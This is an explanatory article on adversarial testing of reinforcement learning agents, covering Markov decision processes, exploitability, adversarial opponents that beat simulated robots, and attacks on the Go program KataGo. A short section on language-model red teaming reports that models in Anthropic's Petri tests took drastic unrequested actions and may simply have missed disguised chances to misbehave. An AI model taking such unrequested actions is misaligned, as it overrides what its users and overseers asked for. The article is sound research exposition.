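# Adversarial testing of reinforcement learning agents and control policies

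## What is being tested, and what can the tester change?

Adversarial testing of reinforcement learning agents is the deliberate search for situations in which a trained agent fails. The tester examines the agent's policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does next. Such policies balance legged robots, drive cars and play board games. Ordinary testing runs a policy on typical cases, while an adversarial tester looks for an opponent, a shove, a sensor error or a patch of ground that makes the policy fail. The adversary is the person or program that chooses these conditions, and many papers call the tested policy the victim.

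Testing a policy resembles red teaming a chatbot, but people cannot read a policy's inputs and outputs, and many of its failures take hundreds of steps to develop.

### A walking robot as a Markov decision process

A policy for a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints might receive sensor readings fifty times a second and send every joint a target angle each time. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of roughly 50 to 200 updates a second for walking controllers, with a faster motor controller underneath that turns the targets into currents or torques. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the 48 numbers that a simple policy for such a robot takes as input: twelve joint angles, twelve joint velocities, the twelve targets from the previous step, six numbers for the body's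 velocity, three for the direction of gravity and three for the operator's command.

The usual mathematical description of this loop is a Markov decision process. The state $s_t$ is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings at step $t$, including things no sensor reports, such as how slippery the floor is. The observation is the part that reaches the policy, here the 48 numbers. The action $a_t$ is the set of twelve targets. A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next after action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $r_t$ is a number that scores each step, for instance high when the robot moves at the commanded speed and low when it stumbles. One whole run of states, observations and actions is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, often with later ones discounted:

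$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and fifty steps a second, a reward one second away is weighted at about 61 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away at less than 1 per cent.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. If a motor weakens as it heats up, for example, the state must include its temperature. The policy may never receive that temperature, which is one reason designers often give policies a short history of readings or an internal memory.

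Reinforcement learning produces such policies by trial and error. A program tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts the network to raise the expected return. Board games fit the same description, with the position as the state and a win as the reward. Some game programs also use Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by trying many sequences of moves, mostly the promising ones. AlphaGo combined reinforcement learning with this kind of search when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

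### Simulation and hardware

Developers commonly train walking policies entirely in a simulator, a program that approximates $T$ with equations of physics. In the humanoid set-up of *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026), the simulator advances 1,000 times a second and the policy acts 50 times a second, so each set of targets lasts twenty physics steps. Most adversarial testing also happens in simulators, because modern ones run thousands of robots at once and simulated falls don't damage hardware.

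Simulators only approximate real physics. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, describe simulated limbs that never bend, foot contacts reduced to single points, and batteries whose voltage never drops under load. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) adds the friction, slack and delay of real motors to this list. A policy can exploit such errors to earn a high return in ways that no physical robot could reproduce. An adversary can exploit them too, so a fall found only in simulation is a hypothesis about the real robot until someone reproduces it there. A policy that survives every simulated push may also still fall on a real floor. The standard remedy is to vary friction, mass and other settings at random during training, which makes policies more robust but somewhat reduces their performance.

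### How language-model red teaming compares

In the simplest form of red teaming a language model, a person writes a prompt, reads the answer and judges whether the model should have given it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) automates most of this. Researchers write short scenario descriptions, an auditor model plays out each scenario in conversation with the target model, and judge models score the transcripts for traits such as deception. In the January 2026 release, two auditors each ran 181 scenarios on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript, giving 1,086 scores. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has since handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

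Testers can still read the transcripts, which can help explain an odd score. After Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had requested. Researchers read the transcripts and concluded that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which were now inconspicuous, rather than become better behaved.

A tester can type any sentence as a prompt for a language model, but can't directly write a walking robot's observation at step 500, which depends on the physics and the policy's 500 earlier actions. The tester has to steer the robot into the situation of interest. Long conversations pose a milder version of this problem, because the target model's earlier replies affect what an auditor can plausibly write next.

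Reading the policy's inputs and outputs works less well. A minute of walking takes 3,000 time steps, in which the policy receives 144,000 numbers and produces 36,000, few of which mean much on their own. Video shows that the robot fell, but seldom which inputs or outputs led to the fall.

Judging partly carries over to control policies, and in one respect it is more reliable. A program can check at every step whether the robot's trunk has touched the ground, and the result is less open to dispute than a judge model's score for deception. But someone must first define the failure event, the exact condition that counts as failure, and the program will miss any kind of failure that nobody thought to define.

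### What the tester can change

A tester can intervene at several points in the loop from state to observation to action to next state. In the table, $\pi(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the tested policy takes action $a$ given observation $o$, and $u$ is the adversary's choice.

| What the tester changes | On the walking robot | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent's actions | A second robot blocks the way | $T(s' \mid s, a, u)$, with $u$ the other agent's action |
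| The observations | The estimate of the body's tilt is a few degrees off | $\pi(a \mid \tilde{o})$, with $\tilde{o}$ close to the true $o$ |
| Forces or actions | Something pushes the trunk, or a motor stops short of its target | $T(s' \mid s, a, u)$, with $u$ a force, or $\tilde{a}$ in place of $a$ |
| The starting conditions and scene | The robot starts off balance, or on ice | the first state $s_0$ and the settings of $T$ |
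| The optimisation pressure on the reward | Training continues for longer on the same reward | $\pi$ itself |

All but the last of these leave the policy alone and alter its circumstances. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, give a general formula for training policies to withstand such changes:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u \in F} \; J(\pi, u)$$

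Here $J$ is the expected return and $F$ is the set of changes the adversary may make. A developer who wants a robust policy has to solve the whole expression, while a tester holds $\pi$ fixed and solves only the inner problem of finding the worst $u$.

The value of a reported failure then depends on $F$. An adversary without limits can always cause a failure, so the result is worthless. Shi and colleagues remark that a push of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot gives no useful information about its controller. They set their limits from experience with robots in the field.

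A tester can also apply optimisation pressure, which means leaving the reward as it is and training the policy harder on it. The aim is to see whether the policy starts reward hacking, scoring highly on the reward while doing badly at what the designers wanted. This differs from the reward attacks often listed in surveys, in which an attacker corrupts the reward during training. Optimisation pressure tests the reward and the training process more than any one finished policy.

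### How much the tester knows

Testers also differ in how much they know about the policy. The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning systems by this measure. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its internal parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its parameters.

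For the walking robot, white-box access means having the network's weights, which let the tester calculate which small change in the 48 inputs would change the twelve outputs most. With black-box access, the tester can only run the policy and record what it does. A manufacturer testing its own robot has no reason to limit itself to black-box access, and NIST gives worst-case analysis as the main purpose of white-box attacks. Black-box results are still useful because they show what an outsider could find.

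The tester's access to the agent's environment also matters. A tester with a simulator can restart a robot from any state as often as needed, while one with only the physical robot has to pick it up after every fall.

### Why a frozen policy becomes part of the environment

Testing a policy with an adversary resembles a two-player game, and such games are hard to solve while both players keep learning. The problem becomes much simpler once the developer freezes the policy's weights.

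Sutton and Barto treat anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. By this rule, a frozen policy is part of the adversary's environment. It responds to each state according to a fixed rule, which may include randomness, and the adversary cannot change that rule.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, put this into symbols for their experiments with simulated wrestling robots. Start with the two-player transition function $T(s' \mid s, a, u)$, where $a$ is the tested policy's action and $u$ the adversary's. In state $s$ the frozen policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. (If the policy receives only an observation, that observation is itself computed from $s$.) Averaging over the policy's possible actions gives

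$$T_\pi(s' \mid s, u) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, u)$$

The tested policy's action no longer appears on the left-hand side, so the next state is given by the present state and the adversary's action alone, as a Markov decision process requires. The same averaging turns the adversary's reward into a function of $s$ and $u$. The two-player game has become a one-player problem, and any algorithm that can train a robot to walk can also train an adversary to make it fall. Frey and colleagues describe proximal policy optimisation as the predominant algorithm for training walking policies, and both Gleave's group and Shi's used it to train their adversaries.

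The argument carries over to false observations. The adversary's action is then the false state $\tilde{s}$ that it shows to the policy, chosen from a permitted set $B(s)$ around the true one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, proved that the expected return of a fixed policy against the strongest such adversary satisfies

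$$V(s) = \min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The worst-case value of a state is the return the policy can expect if the adversary picks the most damaging false reading now, counting the damage it can do later. The false reading affects only the choice of action, and the next state depends on that action and the true state. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for $V$ converges to the correct answer. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a robot with dozens of continuous variables, so testers estimate the answer from simulated runs.

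The reduction requires a frozen policy, so it doesn't cover optimisation pressure on the reward, which acts while the policy is still changing. This assumption is realistic for deployed machines. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. If the policy has an internal memory, the state must also include the contents of that memory, or the Markov property fails. A tester who changes only the starting conditions has a simpler task, a single choice before the first step.

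Black-box access is enough for this kind of search, because the adversary can learn about $T_\pi$ by acting and seeing what happens. The tester still has to choose the adversary's reward. For walking robots, Shi and colleagues penalise the adversary for every step on which the robot has not yet failed. They argue against the more obvious choice, the negative of the tested policy's own reward. Such rewards mostly measure how accurately the robot follows the commanded speed, so an adversary could drive them down by making the robot walk badly without ever making it fall.

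Learning by trial and error can produce a good adversary, but it is not guaranteed to find the best one. If the adversary makes the robot fall, the policy can fail, at least in the simulator, but if it finds no failure, a longer run or a different algorithm might still find one. A formal proof would settle whether the policy can fail, but Frey and colleagues describe verifying legged robots' policies as an open problem.

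A developer who has found failures can train the policy further on the attacks that caused them, a method called adversarial training. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) did this for a language model on a very large scale to help harden OpenAI's GPT-5.6, using an attacker they had trained by reinforcement learning. Retraining replaces $\pi$ and therefore $T_\pi$, so the old adversary learned to act in an environment that no longer exists. Its failure against the new policy is weak evidence of what a new adversary would find.

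## Can an opponent that plays badly beat a well-trained agent?

An adversarial policy is an agent trained to make another policy fail in an environment they share. It can influence the tested policy's sensors only by acting in that environment. Gleave and colleagues compare it to a pedestrian, who can step in front of a driverless car but cannot make a building vanish from its camera image. They found that such an adversary can beat a strong policy while playing very badly by ordinary standards.

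### Equilibrium and exploitability

A two-player zero-sum Markov game is a Markov decision process with two agents, in which one player's reward is the negative of the other's. Let $U(\mu, \nu)$ be the first player's expected return when the first player uses policy $\mu$ and the second uses $\nu$. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a Nash equilibrium as a pair $(\mu^*, \nu^*)$ from which neither player can gain by changing policy alone:

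$$U(\mu, \nu^*) \;\le\; U(\mu^*, \nu^*) \;\le\; U(\mu^*, \nu) \quad \text{for all } \mu, \nu$$

The middle quantity is the value of the game, $v$. A player who uses $\mu^*$ can expect at least $v$ against any opponent. The exploitability of a policy $\mu$ is the amount by which its worst case falls short of that:

$$e(\mu) = v - \min_{\nu} U(\mu, \nu)$$

The opponent that achieves the minimum is called a best response. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes exploitability from the adversary's side, as the amount a best-responding adversary wins beyond its game value. Exploitability is never negative and is zero only for an equilibrium policy.

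In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, and the value of the game is zero. Suppose a player instead chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each.

| Opponent | Expected points per game against the biased player |
|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.10 |
| Always rock | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 |
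| Always scissors | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.10 |
| Paper 60%, rock 20%, scissors 20% | 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

The best response is to always play paper, so the player's exploitability is 0.10. A tester who trains an opponent by trial and error and stops too early might end up with the mixture in the last row. With that opponent, the tester could show only that exploitability is at least 0.04. If training got stuck on always playing rock, the tester would measure no weakness. A trained opponent therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

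Always playing paper is also a terrible strategy in general, because anyone who notices can win every game with scissors. Its exploitability is 1, ten times that of the player it beats. A best response can be this exploitable because it only has to do well against one opponent.

### Why self-play does not guarantee robustness

Developers usually train game-playing policies by self-play, in which an agent learns against copies of itself. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which one agent's policy stays fixed while the other adapts to it, and then they swap roles. Each round resembles an adversarial test, so the final policy might be hard to exploit.

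In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock teaches its opponent to favour paper, which teaches the player to favour scissors, and so on. Savcı (2026) notes in *GARIP* that simple self-play circles the equilibrium in such games without settling on it. The average of all the policies does approach the equilibrium, but developers of neural networks normally keep the last policy and discard the average. One remedy is to train against a mixture of past opponents, so that the agent is less likely to forget how to beat them. Even then, training covers only the kinds of opponent that self-play produces.

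### The fallen blocker

Gleave and colleagues tested policies that other researchers had trained by self-play and released publicly. The policies controlled simulated robots in four games:

- In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it.
- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between two humanoids.
- In Sumo Humans, a humanoid wins by staying on its feet until its opponent falls.
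- Sumo Ants has the same aim but uses four-legged bodies.

Each policy received the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, along with the positions of its opponent's joints. The original training had lasted between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. It pitted each policy against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, so it already included a form of the remedy above.

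The adversaries trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as long as the policies they attacked, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They had only black-box access to the frozen policy but could play unlimited games against it. They received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. Nothing in this reward encouraged strange behaviour. For each tested policy, the researchers trained five adversaries from different random starting points and kept the best.

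In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86 per cent of games, while a normal blocker won 47 per cent against the same runner. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend never stood up either, and it also beat the median kicker more often than normal goalkeepers did.

The Sumo results were weaker. An agent that lies down in Sumo Humans loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of games, one of the three tested policies fell over trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than normal opponents did. The researchers had also changed a rule, which favoured such attacks. If a player fell before its opponent touched it, they counted a loss instead of the original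 game's draw. In Sumo Ants the adversaries did poorly.

### Tests of why it works

To check whether an opponent lying on the floor was simply an obstacle, the researchers blinded the runner by replacing its readings of the opponent's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. They then had it play the same opponents again.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
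|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

The blinded runner won 99 per cent of its games against the adversary, although the same blindness was a handicap against a normal blocker. Blinding a runner would not help it get past a physical obstacle, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner observed. Each of the adversary's poses was a possible position for a real body, but together they led the runner's network to choose bad actions.

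The table also shows that each blocker is better against one of the runners, so the two have no fixed ranking. This is surprising because the contest looks like ordinary sport, where professionals reliably beat amateurs. The same pattern has since appeared in Go. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes adversaries that won more than 97 per cent of games against a leading program, even though amateurs easily defeat them.

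The opponent's unfamiliarity alone does not explain why it confused the runner. The researchers tried opponents that moved at random or not at all, and these won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo. In Kick and Defend they won as often as 30 to 50 per cent of the time, so some kickers often failed without any skilled opposition. This makes a high win rate for an adversarial goalkeeper less impressive.

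The researchers also recorded 128 activations, the outputs of a network's internal units, while each tested policy played different opponents. An attacker in their set-up would not have had access to these. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one normal opponent, then used it to calculate how probable the activations from the other games were. Activations from games against the adversary were the least probable, but those from games against the random opponent were only slightly more probable. The random opponent almost never won outside Kick and Defend, so unusual activations are not enough to cause a loss. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever activations looked unusual would also raise it for harmless random movements.

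Gleave and colleagues suspected that an adversary does better when it controls more of the numbers that the tested policy receives. A humanoid opponent's position supplies 24 of these numbers, while a four-legged opponent's position supplies only 15, which fits the adversaries' poor results in Sumo Ants. But the two bodies differ in other ways, including how easily they fall over, so this comparison is weak evidence.

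*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) later varied the number of inputs without changing the agents' bodies. It used Simple Push, a game in which a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target and an aggressor does not. When the agents could only move in two dimensions, the attack found no adversarial policy. The researchers then let the agents send each other any of 50 tokens, which had no effect on the physics. With this change, an adversary playing the defender achieved almost twice the return of the original self-play defender. An adversary playing the aggressor gained little, even after training for twice as long as the policy it attacked. Extra inputs under the adversary's control seem to help, but it may also matter that the defender knows something the aggressor needs to find out.

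### Training the weakness away

The obvious defence is adversarial training. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the fallen blocker, which cut that blocker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. However, the retrained runner lost its skill against a normal blocker. A second version, trained against both, kept more of that skill, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

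The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. New adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying flat and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging, because the new adversaries had to interfere physically instead of confusing the runner from a distance. But the new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it had already been vulnerable to tripping and the first attack had not revealed this.

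Czempin and Gleave tried training policies against many opponents at once. Their main test was Laser Tag, a grid game in which two agents score by hitting each other with a beam. Ordinary self-play policies trained for 25 million steps, and adversaries needed fewer than 15 million on average to outperform them, although some policies resisted. Adversaries took longer to beat policies trained against populations of 20 to 80 opponents, and larger populations generally helped more. Every opponent trains for as long as the main policy, so a population of 80 needs 81 times as much computation as self-play for the same number of steps. In Simple Push, another test, adversaries did no better than self-play opponents against policies trained this way, and training against two opponents protected the policy about as well as training against more.

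### Teams and bystanders

Many control policies operate in groups, and an attacker may see only part of the situation. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) studied a chase in which a trained team of slow predators pursues faster prey. The attacker controlled the prey, which had only a partial view of the predators because of random dropouts, limited range or a forest that hid agents.

Their method trains a separate policy for each number of visible predators, so a team of three requires four policies, for zero to three in view. Because some of these cases are rare, the method shares experience between neighbouring ones. In one setting, only 4 per cent of the data had no visible predator. During a game, each prey counts the predators it can see and switches to the matching policy.

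Averaged over many settings, the predators' performance fell to between 52 and 59 per cent of its baseline, depending on the type of restriction. The baseline prey moved in straight lines until they hit something, and any competent prey should do better, so two other comparisons are more informative. In one setting, the predators caught prey trained by self-play in 92 per cent of episodes and the adversarial prey in 58 per cent. But the adversarial prey, like the fallen blocker, had specialised in one opponent. Predators following simple hand-written rules caught them 31 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the 26 per cent for the straight-line prey.

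Training the attack took 2.39 per cent of the time needed to train the predators. Five rounds of adversarial training did not stop the attack. Switching among several predator policies made almost no difference if the attacker had trained against all of them, and usually helped somewhat if it had trained against only a third of them.

An adversary doesn't have to take part in the contest. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders to disrupt other agents in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator. They rewarded damage to the tested agents and delays to their task, rather than using the negative of the tested policy's reward, because a bystander has no access to that reward and the situation may not be zero-sum. Since the bystanders could not see everything, the researchers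 also trained a second network to estimate the reward at each step, using the tested agents' eventual success or failure as the training signal.

With bystanders present, the tested agents' success rate fell from 95 to 8 per cent in a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight marines. It fell from 100 to 12 per cent on a simulated highway, and from 72 to 28 per cent at an intersection. In another StarCraft battle, retraining raised the success rate under attack from zero to 80 per cent, but cut the rate without an attack from 95 to 35 per cent.

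Such results are harder to interpret than a loss in a zero-sum game. A car that blocks the road causes delay however well the other cars drive, and this counts as success under the bystanders' reward. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable when agents depend on cooperation, as drivers do. One solution is to restrict the adversary. Czempin and Gleave describe work by Kuutti and colleagues (2021) in which adversarial vehicles could cause only collisions that the tested car was able to prevent. The adversaries still caused crashes, each of which was therefore a mistake by the tested policy.

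### Measuring exploitability

In small games, a computer can find the best response exactly. *StratFormer* (2026) uses Leduc Hold'em, a six-card poker game with 936 information sets, which are the situations a player can distinguish without seeing the opponent's card. *NashDreamer* (2026) queries its trained policy at every information set in its test games, then works through the whole game tree to find each player's best response, so the result has no sampling error. Published figures are not always directly comparable, because a common measure, NashConv, adds the two players' exploitabilities, while *StratFormer* reports half that sum.

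Control tasks have far too many states for this calculation, but Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) built an artificial exception in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*. In their version of poker, a player makes a move by walking across a grid to the matching square, which takes 10 or 20 steps. They calculate how likely the policy is to end on each square, which gives an ordinary poker strategy whose exploitability they can compute exactly. The method requires the players to walk separately, unable to see or obstruct each other, so it would not work for wrestling robots.

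For larger games, researchers follow Gleave's group in freezing the policy and training an adversary, often called an exploiter, against it. Ding reports such tests on agents for the fighting game Street Fighter, from a benchmark that predates the 2026 thesis. Exploiters won between 88 and 100 per cent of matches against the best agents from six training methods. Playing strength was a poor guide to robustness. Among agents on the left of the screen, exploiters beat the one from the most elaborate method, which had an Elo rating (the measure of strength used in chess) of 1,682, in 94 per cent of matches. They beat the one from the simplest two-player method, rated 1,082, in 96 per cent. Human players also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

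*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three exploiters with different algorithms to reduce the risk of relying on a poor one, and reports the strongest result as a lower bound. The weaker two came within 6 per cent of the strongest, which is reassuring, though all three could have missed the same weakness. Longer training does not always help either. In Czempin and Gleave's Laser Tag experiments, the adversaries' average performance got worse after 20 million steps.

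An exploiter also tends to find one way of winning and stop there, as the fallen blocker did before retraining led to the tripping attack. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) search for many different strategies at once. In a game of cat and mouse, their program collects varied ways for the cat to catch a fixed set of mice, then varied ways for the mouse to escape a selection of those cats, and keeps alternating. A tournament picks the opponents for each new round, favouring those that pose different challenges. The resulting collection of attacks gives a developer more information than a single win rate.

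## Do superhuman game players have the same weakness, and can it be trained away?

The simulated wrestlers that Gleave's group beat were not especially skilled, but much stronger policies can be exploited too. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their best adversary won almost every game against a version far stronger than any human. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness, but new adversaries overcame all of them.

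### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned the game by self-play. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. A Monte Carlo tree search uses both to look ahead, and its unit of work is the visit. Each visit starts at the current position, follows moves that the search has already examined and adds one new position for the network to evaluate. Where it is KataGo's turn in a position $x$, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

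$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha \, p(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average estimated chance of winning over the positions examined after $c$, and $p(c)$ is the network's probability for $c$. $S$ counts the positions examined from a given point onwards, and the constant $\alpha$ controls how much the search explores. The second term is large for moves with high $p(c)$ that the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. KataGo then usually plays the move it has examined most.

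Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays at the level of a weak professional with one visit per move, when it only follows its network, and becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. More visits correct some of the network's mistakes. But the search uses the same network to suggest moves and to judge where they lead, so a consistent error in the network can persist even after many visits.

### Training the adversary

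Wang's group trained their adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. Like KataGo, the adversary used a network and a tree search. An ordinary search predicts the opponent's replies with the player's own network, but the adversary's search sampled them from the output of KataGo's network. This required grey-box access, meaning the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

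The predicted replies came from KataGo's network alone, so they were less accurate when the real KataGo was searching. The researchers also tried running a full KataGo search for each reply, which improved the predictions but multiplied the adversary's computation by the number of visits KataGo used.

An adversary with random weights would lose every game against a strong opponent, so the researchers started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. After reaching the strongest network, they gradually increased its search to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary's network had about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million.

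### The first attack and a dispute about scoring

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. The computer rules count every stone still on the board as alive, so KataGo got no points for territory that contained the adversary's stones.

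Critics objected that the attack exploited a technicality. Human players would agree that the stray stones were doomed and remove them before counting, which would make KataGo the winner. Some suspected that KataGo had passed early because it was following human conventions. Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off its features for human-style play, and that these computer rules were the most common ones in its training. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and after its last move the network's estimate of its chance of winning was always above 99.5 per cent.

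The objection still has some force, because a mistake about when to stop playing reveals little about skill at Go. The attack also failed once KataGo used 32 or more visits. The researchers prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, but a new adversary trained against it discovered the cyclic attack. This attack answers the objection better because it ends in an ordinary capture and does not depend on the scoring method.

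The patch also created a new fault. In a stand-off called seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right choice is to pass. The patched KataGo had to move anyway, and another adversary learned to set up such stand-offs.

### The cyclic attack

The adversary first places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo is likely to control. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones, and the adversary slowly builds a wall around that ring. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside or breaking through the wall, but it plays elsewhere until escape is impossible. The adversary then fills the last empty points and removes the whole ring from the board.

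A Go expert on Wang's team analysed one such game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. The adversary started its small group at move 20 and began the outer wall at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have rescued the ring with simple moves that the expert thought even someone who had played for a few months might find. In many games, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99 per cent until a move or so before the capture.

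The adversary used 600 visits per move and won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Because there were only 50 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 58 to 84 per cent. To finish these games in reasonable time, the researchers ran KataGo's search in 1,024 parallel threads, which weakens its play somewhat for a given number of visits.

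More search helps KataGo avoid some losing moves. The expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary while using 1,600 visits, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of those positions. But the final adversary had trained against deeper search and set its traps earlier. In five positions from games this adversary won against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo chose a losing move even with a billion.

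### Beginners, experts and other programs

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary. The adversary then played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's, which may have handicapped it. The researchers doubt this mattered much because the adversary also did poorly against some older versions of KataGo.

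The expert, Kellin Pelrine, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. He also won after giving it a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other players have reproduced the attack, and *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, lists five programs besides KataGo that are vulnerable to it.

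The adversary itself transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against leading professionals. Pelrine did better because he could adapt the general idea to a new opponent. Someone could therefore discover an attack on a public program and use it against a private one that they cannot query freely.

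Timbers and colleagues (2022) separately attacked a replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90 per cent of games when the replica played without search and 65 per cent when it searched with 800 visits.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's main developer, started adversarial training against the cyclic attack. He selected positions from the adversary's games, added variations by hand, and had 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games start from them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. Wang's group then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

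Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had received a year of this training. One of their adversaries found the gift attack, which won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. It exploits a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo gives away two of its own for no benefit. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but here the rule forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

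A second adversary found a new form of the cyclic attack. After Wu added positions from this attack and the gift attack to the training data, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91 per cent to zero by May 2024. The new cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent. Tseng's group then trained another adversary against the May 2024 network. This adversary led KataGo to form a larger, oblong ring and won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

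### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried repeated adversarial training, starting with the original KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo on a mixture of self-play (82 per cent of games) and games against the latest adversary (18 per cent), then froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it. After nine rounds, KataGo was about 107 Elo points weaker in normal play than the original at 4,096 visits, though still superhuman.

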